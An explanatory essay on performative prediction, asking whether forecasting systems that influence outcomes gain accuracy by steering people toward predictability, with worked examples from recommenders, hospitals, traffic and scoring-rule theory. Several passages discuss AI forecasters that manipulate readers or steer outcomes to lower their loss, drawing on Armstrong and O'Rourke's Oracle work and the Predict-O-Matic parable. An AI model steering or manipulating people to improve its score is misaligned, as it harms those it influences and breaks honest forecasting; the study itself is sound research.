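# Do predictors that influence people gain by making them more predictable?

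## How a forecast can lower its own error by changing the outcome

Performative prediction is prediction in which the forecast itself changes the outcome. For example, a video platform estimates how likely a visitor is to click on each video and puts the most likely ones where the visitor will see them first. People click more on what they see first, so a forecast that someone will click on a cooking video helps to produce the click, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. A forecast can also make itself less accurate. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Economists argued over public forecasts long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern held in 1928 that publishing a forecast must make it wrong. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954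 that an accurate public forecast exists whenever outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps.

Engineers usually judge a predictor by its accuracy. A predictor that influences its own targets can improve its score by forecasting better or by making the outcomes easier to forecast. On the video platform, for example, its forecasts could lead visitors' tastes to narrow or settle, which would make their clicks more predictable. The predictability incentive is the gain in score that a predictor gets when its own influence makes the outcome easier to forecast.

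### Loss, data and retraining

Engineers train a predictor by adjusting it to make a number called the loss as small as they can. Here the loss measures how wrong the forecasts are, and a common choice is squared error. For example, if a click counts as 1, no click counts as 0, and the software gives a click a probability of 0.7, the loss is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, when the visitor clicks and (0 − 0.7)², or 0.49, when the visitor doesn't. Training reduces the average loss over many past cases.

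Some of that average would remain even if every forecast were perfect. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, split the expected squared error of a yes-or-no forecast into two parts. With p for the forecast and q for the true probability, the split is

expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The squared gap (p − q)² is zero when the forecast equals the true probability. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the irreducible uncertainty. It is 0.25 for a visitor who clicks half the time, and 0.09 for one who clicks either nine times in ten or one time in ten. An accuracy score therefore improves whenever q moves away from one half, in either direction. This differs from the more familiar commercial incentive, because a platform that earns money from clicks gains only when q goes up.

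The training data come from a distribution, the overall pattern of who visits, what they see and how often they click. In performative prediction, deploying the predictor changes this distribution, which textbook machine learning assumes stays the same. The platform trains a model on old clicks and deploys it, and the model changes what people see and click, so it no longer fits. The platform then collects new clicks and retrains, which changes the clicks again. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, treat this loop as the basic structure of the problem.

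*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) compares two hospital models whose forecasts can change what happens to patients. One estimates the chance that a patient will die. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies, so the forecast helps make itself true. The other estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high estimate triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, which helps make the forecast wrong.

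### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that gave the field its name, put this loop into the language of machine learning. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their main device is the distribution map, D(θ): for each model θ, it gives the distribution that results from deploying that model. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

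PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data from D(θ).

Here θ affects both the forecasts and the data, whereas in ordinary machine learning the data come from a fixed distribution D and θ affects only the forecasts.

The map does not specify the mechanism, so it applies equally well to a driver changing roads and a viewer changing tastes. In its basic form it also has no memory, so the same model always leads to the same data, whatever came before it. That is a big simplification for tastes, which build up over months, and later papers have added memory to the framework.

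When the data depend on the model, "the best model" can mean two things. A performatively stable model is the best predictor of the data it brings about, with those data held fixed. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models, where each model is scored on the data it would bring about. The two are the same when forecasts have no influence, but otherwise they generally differ.

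In practice, stability is much easier to check than optimality. An engineer can collect data under the deployed model and fit the best model to those data. If the best fit is the model already deployed, that model is stable. To check optimality, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the engineer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data it would produce, and those data do not exist until someone deploys that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data never give a reason to change the model, even though a different model might have a smaller loss on the data it would produce.

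A small example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the gap. They use a biased coin, which can stand for a visitor who either clicks or does not. Without any influence, one kind of visitor clicks with probability 1/2 + μ and the other with probability 1/2 − μ. A forecast above or below 1/2 then moves the true probability in the same direction, by α times the forecast's distance from 1/2. The number α is the influence strength.

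The model that is best without influence places its forecasts μ away from one half. The stable model places them further out, μ/(1 − α) away, and the optimal model places them furthest, μ/(1 − 2α) away. When μ and α are both 0.2, the figures for the keener kind of visitor are as follows.

| Model | Forecast | True probability after deployment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without influence | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
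| Performatively stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecast is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, meaning that it equals the true probability once the platform has acted on it. The optimal model's forecast overstates the chance of a click by almost seven percentage points, but it still has the lowest loss because the overstatement has made the visitor slightly more predictable.

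### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a way to see where such a gain comes from. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement, and write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of θ on data from D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation holds because the added and subtracted terms cancel. It separates two things that a single accuracy score combines. The first, Risk(θ, D(φ)), is the new model's loss on the data as they are now, and lowering it is learning. The second, the difference in brackets, is how much that loss changes because deploying the new model changes the data, and lowering it is steering.

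In the coin example, a platform using the stable model has a loss of 0.1875. On the current data, the optimal model does worse, at 0.1944, because its forecasts are too extreme. But deploying it shifts the data, and this steering term of −0.0111 brings its loss down to 0.1833. The ordinary test scores a candidate only on existing data, so the platform would reject the optimal model even though it has the lower loss once deployed.

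The predictability incentive covers only steering that benefits the predictor by lowering q(1 − q), but predictors can steer people for other reasons. A school district that forecasts which students will drop out wants to change the outcome, and Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, note that a loss can express this aim directly. If y is 1 for a student who graduates and 0 for one who does not, the loss 1 − y ignores the forecast and favours graduation. Similarly, a platform that steers visitors toward profitable videos may change their tastes, but it has no reason to care whether they become predictable.

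When a predictor's loss measures accuracy and its deployment affects the outcomes it predicts, it may be able to steer those outcomes in ways that reduce their irreducible uncertainty. If so, a performatively optimal predictor will steer them until further steering would add more loss from forecast error than it removes by lowering uncertainty.

We can expect some steering at the optimum because slightly exaggerating an accurate forecast usually lowers the loss. The forecast error is squared, so a small exaggeration adds very little to the loss, while the uncertainty falls roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. In the coin example, raising the stable forecast from 0.75 to 0.76 adds about 0.00006 to the loss through error and removes about 0.001 through uncertainty. The argument requires the outcome to follow the forecast at least a little, and it does not apply at exactly one half, where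 a small push in either direction leaves the uncertainty almost unchanged.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the gap in loss between a stable predictor and an optimal one is close to its maximum. The probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to one half, and one point below it for higher forecasts. A predictor that alternates between one half and slightly more is stable and right on average, so an observer who looked only at the data would find nothing wrong with it. But its loss is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can get in this setting. A constant forecast of 0 makes the event happen one time in a hundred and has a loss of 0.01, and a constant forecast of 1 has the same loss.

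In the same case, ordinary retraining can undo such a gain. The forecast starts at a flat 0 and the event happens 1% of the time, so an engineer who refits the model to the data moves the forecast to 0.01. The event then happens 2% of the time, and the next refit moves the forecast to 0.02. Each refit corrects a real error of one percentage point, but after about fifty of them the forecast has reached 0.5 and the loss has risen from 0.01 to 0.25. The example is artificial, since hardly any real forecast moves its outcome one for one. Still, it shows that a procedure that lowers loss on the current data at each step may not find the model with the lowest performative risk.

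### Where the worry came from

The definitions come from performative prediction, but people who worry about advanced AI had already reached a similar concern separately. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an "Oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. Even with this restriction, its answers affect the world, and an Oracle with a reward to maximise might pick answers that manipulate the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke were concerned with manipulation and escape more than with the world becoming too predictable, but they did single out questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

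One proposed remedy removes the reward for steering the outcome. With some small probability, nobody sees the system's answer, and an automatic process scores it against what later happens. Otherwise, people read the answer and the system earns no reward. Since a hidden answer cannot influence anything, the system cannot raise its score by influencing the outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. A public forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company was on course for a profit of 6 and the network publicly forecast 6, the company made 7.8, whereas a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones, because it had learned to forecast what profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts.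 For some questions, the error in public forecasts is a serious drawback of the design.

The best-known expression of the predictability worry is "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story that Abram Demski posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2019. Its characters argue about what the Predict-O-Matic, a forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy, will do to the world. One of them recalls George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, and attributes it to the pursuit of accuracy rather than to politics or spite, since the boot is "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error" (quoted in NunoSempere, 2020, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a related claim about recommenders and their users.

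The image is fictional, and there was little evidence for it. NunoSempere looked for real cases of the problems in the story. The post's example of the push toward predictability is the history of surnames. States imposed fixed family names so that officials could identify, tax and conscript people. This made people easier for an authority to count, but it involved no trained predictor. NunoSempere ends the post by asking readers for more examples of prediction systems that make the world more predictable.

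It also describes an incentive to make outcomes less predictable. Traders in a prediction market profit by beating the current price, so someone who can alter an event does best to bet on an unlikely outcome and then bring it about. The market creates this incentive even though it also pays for accurate forecasts. Whether a predictor gains from surprising outcomes depends on whether the score compares a forecast with the outcome alone or also with other people's forecasts.

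### Three questions

Discussions of the subject often run together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Whether the incentive is present depends on the score and the world, and we can answer much of that question mathematically. The forecasts must influence the outcomes, the score must reward accuracy, some reachable state of the world must be less uncertain than the current one, and the score must be based on outcomes that the forecasts have influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke's hidden answers do not meet the last condition, and neither does a model that engineers train once on old records and never score again.

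Even when a predictor could lower its loss by changing the outcome, training may never teach it to do so. Researchers call an incentive hidden if the learning method does not act on it, and revealed if the method would learn to. Hidden incentives are easy to mistake for revealed ones. For example, the forum post *Predictors as Agents* argued that a powerful predictor would choose, among self-fulfilling forecasts, those that lead to the most predictable futures. Its author later withdrew the argument in a note at the top. Suppose a model gives future A a probability of 70% and future B 30%, and its influence makes each come about that often. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the data, which they already match. If B is easier to describe, the model will learn to describe B well, but nothing in the training makes B more common.

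The reply does not cover every method. In the comments under John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Lukas Finnveden argued that if a system's forecasts affect the data later used to score it, a long enough search should favour models that find self-fulfilling forecasts. Maxwell answered that standard training fits a model to situations and outcomes already on record. Each was probably right about the procedure he was describing. The time span over which a method adds up its loss matters too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best prediction possible, without choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. A myopic predictor could still gain by influencing the outcome it is forecasting, but not by spending months making a viewer easier to predict.

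Viewers' tastes or writers' sentences could become more alike after people start to use a predictor, which researchers call homogenization, even if training gives the predictor no incentive to cause this. In the same comment thread, Demski imagined a person who often asks the system what he is going to do, and then does it if he can. The first ordinary forecasts make his behaviour "somewhat more predictable than it normally would be". The system learns the new pattern and predicts it, and he becomes more regular still, even though he isn't trying to and the training method isn't designed to make him so. An observer who saw only his habits could not tell whether they came from this loop or from a predictor that had learned to steer him.

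## Mathematical models: how much a predictor gains from lower uncertainty

Even when a predictor can lower its loss by steering, the gain may be too small for the incentive to matter much. In the coin example, the optimal predictor's loss was only about 0.004 below the stable predictor's. Simple mathematical models give the exact size of this gain and show what makes it grow.

### Error and uncertainty

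The split into forecast error and irreducible uncertainty holds for any numerical outcome, such as minutes watched or next year's inflation. Let y be the outcome, m its true mean and f the forecast. The miss, y − f, is the sum of (y − m) and (m − f), and squaring it gives

(y − f)² = (y − m)² + 2(y − m)(m − f) + (m − f)².

The middle term averages to zero, because m − f is a fixed number and the distances of y above and below its mean cancel out. What remains is

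expected loss = (f − m)² + variance of y,

where the variance is the average squared distance between the outcome and its mean. When the forecast influences the outcome, both terms can depend on it.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean determines the variance. Tsoy and colleagues count a yes as +1/2 and a no as −1/2, so an even chance of a yes gives a mean of zero and a 70% chance gives a mean of 0.2. The square of the outcome is always 1/4, so the variance is 1/4 − m², where m is the mean. This equals q(1 − q), where q is the probability of a yes.

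### A single forecast

In their model, θ is the forecast, on the same scale from −1/2 to 1/2, and people respond to it according to

m = αθ + (1 − |α|)s.

Here s is the mean the outcome would have without influence, and α is the influence strength, between −1 and 1. If α is 0.2, the new mean is one-fifth of the forecast plus four-fifths of s. When α is positive, a forecast of s leaves the mean at s, so the forecaster can be accurate without changing anything.

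Suppose the forecaster knows α and s, makes one forecast, and gets its score after people have responded. Putting the response into the loss gives

expected loss = 1/4 − 2(1 − |α|)sθ + (1 − 2α)θ².

If α is below 1/2, the loss is lowest at

θ* = (1 − |α|)s / (1 − 2α),

or at the nearer end of the scale if θ* falls outside it. If α is 1/2 or more, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%. For an event with a 51% chance and an α of 0.5, the forecaster does best to announce 100%, which raises the chance to 75.5%.

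Tsoy and colleagues measure two side effects. The bias is the gap between the forecast and the mean that results from it, and the shift is how far the mean has moved from s. For positive α, as long as the forecast stays inside the scale,

bias = α(1 − α)s / (1 − 2α) and shift = α²s / (1 − 2α).

Both have the same sign as s. The forecaster therefore overstates the probability of events that are more likely than not and understates the probability of the others, and the outcomes move in the same direction.

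For an event with a 70% chance, s is 0.2. If α is 0.2, the best forecast is 76.7%, which raises the event's chance to 71.3%. The exaggeration adds 0.0028 of error but removes 0.0055 of uncertainty, so the loss falls from 0.2100 to 0.2073. If α is 0.4, the formula puts θ* above 100%, so the best forecast is 100%. The event then happens 82% of the time. The forecast is wrong by 18 percentage points, but the loss is 0.18, still lower than the 0.2100 from forecasting 70%.

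| Influence strength α | Best forecast | True probability afterwards | Expected loss | Gain over the honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 0.2099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.3% | 0.2095 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.2073 | 0.0027 |
| 0.3 | 85.0% | 74.5% | 0.2010 | 0.0090 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82.0% | 0.1800 | 0.0300 |

### Why weak influence earns so little

To see where the gain comes from, start at the honest forecast s and raise it by a small amount δ. The mean then rises by αδ. The error grows from zero to (1 − α)²δ², while the uncertainty falls by 2αsδ + α²δ². The net gain is

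2αsδ − (1 − 2α)δ²,

which is largest when δ = αs/(1 − 2α). At that point the gain is

α²s² / (1 − 2α).

Influence strength affects the gain in two ways. When influence is weak, each point of exaggeration removes only a little uncertainty, so the forecaster should exaggerate only a little. Halving the influence strength α from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the gain by about four-fifths. In the coin example, the stable forecast's distance from one half, s, is 0.25, and the same formula gives a gain of 0.004.

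The formulas also imply a limit on the gain from steering, which is a serious objection to the worry about predictability. For any event, a single round of steering with positive influence α can lower the expected loss by at most α²/4, or about 0.0006 when α is 0.05. Correcting an ordinary forecast error of three percentage points would lower the loss by 0.0009, so a company with so little influence would usually do better to improve its model.

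The forecaster also has to estimate s from past cases, and exaggerating the forecast magnifies any error in the estimate. Tsoy and colleagues found that a plain average of past outcomes can beat the exaggerated forecast when the sample is small. For a 70% event, their formulas imply that exaggeration starts to beat the plain average at roughly 40 past cases if α is 0.2, and at roughly 200 if α is 0.05. A large platform has far more data than that about its users as a group, but it may not have 200 comparable choices by one person.

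The main reply is that the gain grows much faster than the influence. Doubling α from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the gain by eleven in the table. The gain can also be a larger share of the loss when an event is already likely. With an α of 0.2 and an event that would otherwise be 90% likely, the best forecast, 100%, lowers the loss from 0.09 to 0.08. How strongly real platforms influence their users has to be measured.

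### Repeated forecasts

A second reply is that most recommenders make forecasts about the same people repeatedly. Tsoy and colleagues let part of each shift carry over to the next round. Before the next forecast has any effect, the natural tendency is λ times the last round's mean plus 1 − λ times a long-run mean π. The forecaster minimises the sum of its losses over all future rounds, with each round counting γ times as much as the one before it.

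The paper's illustrations use a λ of 0.8, a γ of 0.5 and a π of 0.2. With an α of only 0.1, the best long-run forecast is 76.4%, and the event happens 72.3% of the time. The loss per round is 0.2020, compared with 0.2100 for an honest forecaster. This gain of 0.0080 is sixteen times the single-round gain for the same α. A constant forecast eventually moves the mean more than three times as far as it does in one round, because most of each shift carries over to the next round. With an α of 0.2, the long-run forecast reaches 100%, the event happens 87% of the time, and the loss falls to 0.133.

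A forecaster that cares about later rounds therefore has a much stronger incentive than the single-round formula suggests, as long as people's habits persist. Repetition would not add to the incentive if each response faded before the next forecast.

The timing of the score also matters. So far, the predictor has been scored after people responded to its forecast. Tsoy and colleagues call this slow deployment, giving the example of an estimate of a drug's effectiveness, which a company can update only after a long trial. In rapid deployment, the predictor is scored before people have adapted to its latest forecast, as when a navigation service updates its traffic predictions every few minutes.

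With rapid deployment and a single round, the honest forecast is best, because the forecast comes too late to change the outcome it is scored on. Adding a second round restores the incentive to steer. For a 70% event with an α of 0.2 and a second round that counts 90% as much as the first, the best opening forecast is 73.7%. This forecast is less accurate in the first round, but it raises the event's chance to 70.7% in the second, when the forecaster can announce that figure honestly. A myopic predictor, which ignores later rounds, therefore gains from steering under slow deployment but not under rapid deployment.

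In the long-run version of rapid deployment, strong positive influence can also make the mean settle at one of two values, depending on where it began. Two people who start with nearly identical tastes could end up at different values.

### Forecasts that work against themselves

When α is negative, people move away from the forecast. In the paper's traffic example, a service predicts which of two roads will be less busy, and drivers crowd onto the road it recommends. Suppose α is −0.2 and road A would be less busy 70% of the time without forecasts. Three ways of forecasting under slow deployment compare as follows.

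| Forecaster | Forecast | True probability afterwards | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70.0% | 62.0% | 0.2420 |
| Forecasts what will happen | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Minimises performative risk | 61.4% | 63.7% | 0.2317 |

Tsoy and colleagues compare the top and bottom rows, which differ by a large amount, 9α²s²/(1 − 2α), or about 0.0103 here. But nearly all of this difference comes from learning. A service that accounts for the drivers' response and forecasts honestly already gains 0.0098. Steering adds only 0.0005, which the service gets by understating road A's advantage so that fewer drivers switch to it.

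The predictor still gains from certainty, but here that incentive limits the effect of its forecasts. All three forecasts make the outcome less certain than it would be without them, the optimal one least of all. To keep road A's chance at 70%, the service would have to announce 30%. Someone who wants forecasts to change behaviour as little as possible would therefore choose the optimal predictor over the naive one when influence is negative, and the naive one when it is positive.

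With slow deployment, traffic evens out between the roads over many rounds, which is usually good. The same happens with rapid deployment if influence is weak, but if influence is strong, the forecasts swing from one extreme to the other and the traffic swings with them. In every case, the bias sends some drivers down the worse road.

In the paper's drug example, influence is positive because patients who expect a drug to work may do better on it. If the drug cures more than half of them, a company that minimises performative risk will overstate its effectiveness. This makes it harder for doctors to find the best drug, but the placebo effect cures a few more patients. The formulas give a worse result for a drug that cures only 30% of patients. With an α of 0.2, the forecast that minimises performative risk is 23.3%, and it lowers the cure rate to 28.7%. The accuracy score improves because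 the lower cure rate makes each patient's outcome easier to predict.

### What the forecaster has to know

These results assume that the forecaster knows how people will respond. Tsoy and colleagues dropped this assumption in simulations. In one, a program announced 0% or 100% at random for four rounds, estimated the response from the outcomes, and then used the best policy for that estimate. With 100 outcomes per round and an α of 0.15, its forecasts soon reached the values the theory predicts.

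Models with many parameters need more experiments. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes deploying a series of random models, estimating the population's response from the results, and then looking for the model with the lowest performative risk. In their simulation of credit scoring, this method took a few thousand samples. A general search method that did not model the response had not fully converged after a million.

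An engineer usually knows the formula for the loss but not how the population will respond. The method in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) computes the loss from the formula and estimates the response by deploying slightly different models and comparing the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an engineer who can write an accurate simulation of the population can skip the real experiments.

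Experimenting on people also changes them. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the data make the model look better than it is. A predictor in that position could misjudge how far and in which direction to steer people.

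The need for experiments limits the incentive in practice. Finding the optimal forecasts in the tables requires an estimate of α, or at least a comparison between deployed models. A company that only refits its model to recent clicks makes no such comparison. With positive influence and a population that starts at its long-run mean, refitting gives the honest forecast and no shift.

### Outcomes other than yes or no

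Tsoy and colleagues say that their straight-line response is a first approximation, and they expect the results to carry over best where influence is weak. This weakens one reply to the objection about small gains, because the single-round gain becomes large only when α is large, where the approximation is least reliable.

The yes-or-no outcome is a bigger restriction, because any change in its mean also changes its variance, unless the new mean is equally far from one half on the other side. Average minutes watched, by contrast, can rise from ten to twenty while the variance stays the same. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the forecast changes the mean of a bell-shaped distribution but not its spread. The best forecast is then the honest one, and the predictor gains nothing from steering the outcome.

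The incentive returns if the forecast changes the spread of outcomes. In another of their examples, the mean is fixed and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is proportional to the forecast. Suppose the mean is 10 minutes and the standard deviation is half the forecast. An honest forecast of 10 has an expected squared error of 25, all of it from the variance. A forecast of 8 misses the mean by 2, which adds 4 to the expected squared error, but it lowers the variance to 16, for a total of 20.

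Miller and colleagues also describe a case in which the outcome's mean always equals the forecast and its spread grows in proportion to the forecast. Comparing forecasts with average outcomes therefore cannot show which forecast is better, but the loss is lowest when the forecast is zero, because the outcome then has no spread. A predictor that minimised performative risk would forecast zero and make the outcome zero.

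Economic forecasts have a more realistic source of variance, which is that the forecaster may not know how strongly a policymaker will react. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) studies this case. For example, suppose inflation will be 4% if a central bank does nothing, and the bank's target is 2%. The bank is equally likely to do nothing or to lower inflation by the full gap between the forecast and the target. The honest forecast, which equals the average outcome it produces, is 3.33%. Inflation then turns out to be either 4% or 2.67%, so the expected squared error is the variance, 0.44. A forecast of 3.2% leads to 4% or 2.8%. It is 0.2 points below the average outcome, which adds 0.04 to the expected squared error, but the variance falls to 0.36, so the total is only 0.40.

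The forecaster gains by moving the forecast toward the target, which makes the bank's uncertain reaction smaller. If the forecaster knew exactly what the bank would do, the reaction would add no variance and the honest forecast would be best. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer this incentive as one possible reason why the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts were biased for long periods between 1980 and 2019, in a direction that changed over time. The pattern alone cannot show that the staff were trying to reduce the variance of inflation.

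The direction of influence also matters in models with many inputs. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) studies regression models that engineers retrain until they are stable, with a penalty that keeps their parameters small. When the engineers choose the best penalty, the loss is lower if the model's influence reinforces existing trends. These models therefore get some of the benefit of positive influence even though they do not steer.

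### More predictable is not the same as more alike

A predictor usually knows something about each person, such as which videos they watched last week. Its irreducible uncertainty is the variance that remains given that knowledge. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, relates this to the variance in the whole population:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' means.

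Each group consists of people whom the predictor cannot tell apart. If it can tell the groups apart, it can give each one its own forecast, so differences between groups do not add to its loss and only the first term on the right counts.

Suppose a platform has two equally large groups of viewers and forecasts whether each viewer will click on a cooking video. At first, 60% of one group and 40% of the other click. The platform could make both groups more predictable by moving their click rates toward opposite extremes, 100% and 0%, or by bringing both rates close to the same extreme.

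| Click rates | Average variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

An accurate predictor that recognises the groups has the same loss, 0.09, in the last two rows, even though the viewers have become far more different from each other in one row and behave identically in the other. The predictability incentive therefore does not favour either outcome. In the coin example, the optimal predictor also made people more different from each other, by making the keener visitors keener and the others less keen.

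If the predictor cannot recognise the groups, however, it has to give everyone the same forecast, and its loss is the total variance. Moving the groups' click rates from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10% does not reduce this loss, because the overall rate is still one half. The loss falls only if the overall rate moves away from one half, and it reaches zero only when everyone makes the same choice. A predictor that knows little about individuals therefore gains more from making them alike than one that knows them well.

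*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) uses the same two terms to describe what people consume. Intra-user diversity is the average variance within each person's choices, and inter-user diversity is the variance between people's averages. The paper measures the filter bubble effect, in which people with different tastes consume different things, by dividing inter-user diversity by intra-user diversity. Homogenization is strongest when both diversities are low. For the two groups of viewers, the ratio rises from 0.04 to 1.8 when the platform pushes them apart, and falls to zero when it makes them identical.

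*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which each person's consumption narrowed over time under every recommender tested, while the degree of homogenization varied.

A fall in the variety of people's choices is weak evidence that they have become easier to predict. Someone who plays jazz every morning and metal every evening has varied tastes, but a predictor that knows the time of day can easily forecast which genre they will play. If someone picks at random among ten similar jazz albums, their tastes are narrow, but it is hard to predict which album they will choose. A rise in similarity between people is even weaker evidence that they have become easier to predict.

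### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

A designer who wanted to remove the incentive might stop minimising performative risk and require only calibration. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo proves that, if calibration means passing a chosen set of statistical tests, an efficient method can always find a calibrated predictor, however abruptly people respond to forecasts.

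For each forecast, one such method weights its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases with similar forecasts. It then picks the forecast at which the weighted errors cancel, or 0% or 100% if no such forecast exists. After many rounds, the final predictor chooses at random among the forecasting rules from all rounds. Its calibration error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

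For yes-or-no outcomes, Perdomo shows that a suitable kind of calibration also makes a predictor performatively stable. The method corrects errors without comparing the outcomes that different models would produce, so it does not tend toward the optimal predictor.

A predictor can pass every test that treats almost identical forecasts almost identically, yet explain none of the variance in what happens. In Perdomo's example, the event is a coin flip and the predictor alternates between forecasting one half and slightly more. Each forecast is wrong by one percentage point, but the two errors have opposite signs, so they cancel in any such test. Perdomo notes that the same construction works separately for each kind of person, so giving the predictor more information about people need not help.

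The optimal predictors in this example, which always forecast 0% or always 100%, lower the loss by removing nearly all of the variance in the outcome. The calibrated predictor leaves the outcome as uncertain as it can be. Neither kind of predictor explains any variance, because neither helps anyone tell in advance which cases will turn out differently from the rest.

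## Probability forecasts and advice scored for accuracy

Most of the results so far use squared error, so the incentive to steer could be specific to that formula. Anyone who pays a forecaster or trains a forecasting system can choose a different scoring formula. Statisticians have long studied which formulas reward honest forecasts, but they usually assumed that a forecast cannot affect the outcome.

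### Why near-certain outcomes score higher

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, with higher numbers being better. When the forecast has no influence on the outcome, a scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) notes that strictly proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest.

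Two of these rules, the quadratic score and the log score, come up repeatedly. For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic score is 1 minus twice the squared error. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 100% gets a log score of zero if it comes true and minus infinity if it does not. The usual training loss for language models is the log score with its sign reversed.

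Let G(q) be the score an honest forecaster expects when an event's true probability is q, which is the best expected score attainable. Under the quadratic score, G is 0.5 when the event has an even chance, 0.82 when it has a 90% chance and 1 when it is certain. Under the log score, G is −0.693, −0.325 and 0 for the same probabilities.

Every strictly proper rule has this pattern in some form. Under the quadratic score, a forecast of 70% scores 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it does not, so its expected score is 0.02 + 0.8q, which is a straight line when plotted against q. Every other forecast has its own straight line, and an honest forecaster's expected score is the height of the highest line at the true q. The upper edge of a set of straight lines bends upward, so G is convex. The best expected score for an event with an even chance is therefore lower than the average of the best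 scores for a certain event and an impossible one.

In an online discussion of this research, one commenter wondered whether a rule could have a flat G, so that certain and uncertain events would pay the same. It could not reward accuracy. By a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, a forecast p of a yes-or-no event with true probability q has the expected score

G(p) + G′(p)(q − p),

where G′ is the slope of G. If G is flat, its slope is zero and every forecast earns the same amount. The curvature that makes a wrong forecast costly also makes certainty pay.

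### Why the best forecast is rarely self-fulfilling

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that forecasts don't influence the outcome. They write f(p) for the true probability after the forecaster announces p, and call a forecast honest if it is self-fulfilling, meaning f(p) = p. They assume the forecaster knows f and picks the forecast with the highest expected score.

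Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the only honest forecast can score worse than a dishonest one. If an event's true probability always matched the forecast, so that announcing 60% gave it a 60% chance, every forecast would be honest. Because G, the expected score of an honest forecast, is strictly convex, some other forecast would score higher on average than 60%. If the true probability instead shifted slightly from the forecast toward 60%, only 60% would be honest. But expected scores would barely change, so the other forecast would still score higher on average, despite being slightly wrong.

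This is the normal case. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic score, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

p − f(p) = α(p − 1/2),

where p is the best forecast and α is the influence strength at that point. In the coin example, the optimal predictor's gap of 6.7 percentage points is 0.2 times its forecast's distance from one half. The gap disappears only if the forecast has no influence or happens to be exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes. If nature draws the response f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best forecast is self-fulfilling is zero, leaving aside forecasts that rule some outcome out entirely.

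The equation also limits the error to α/2, or ten percentage points when α is 0.2, because no forecast is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. For other scoring rules, the limit is the influence strength α times the steepness of G divided by its curvature. The steepness measures how much the forecaster gains from a more certain outcome, and the curvature measures how much a misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score. Under the log score, the error for a yes-or-no event is at most about 0.22α, less than half the limit for the quadratic score.

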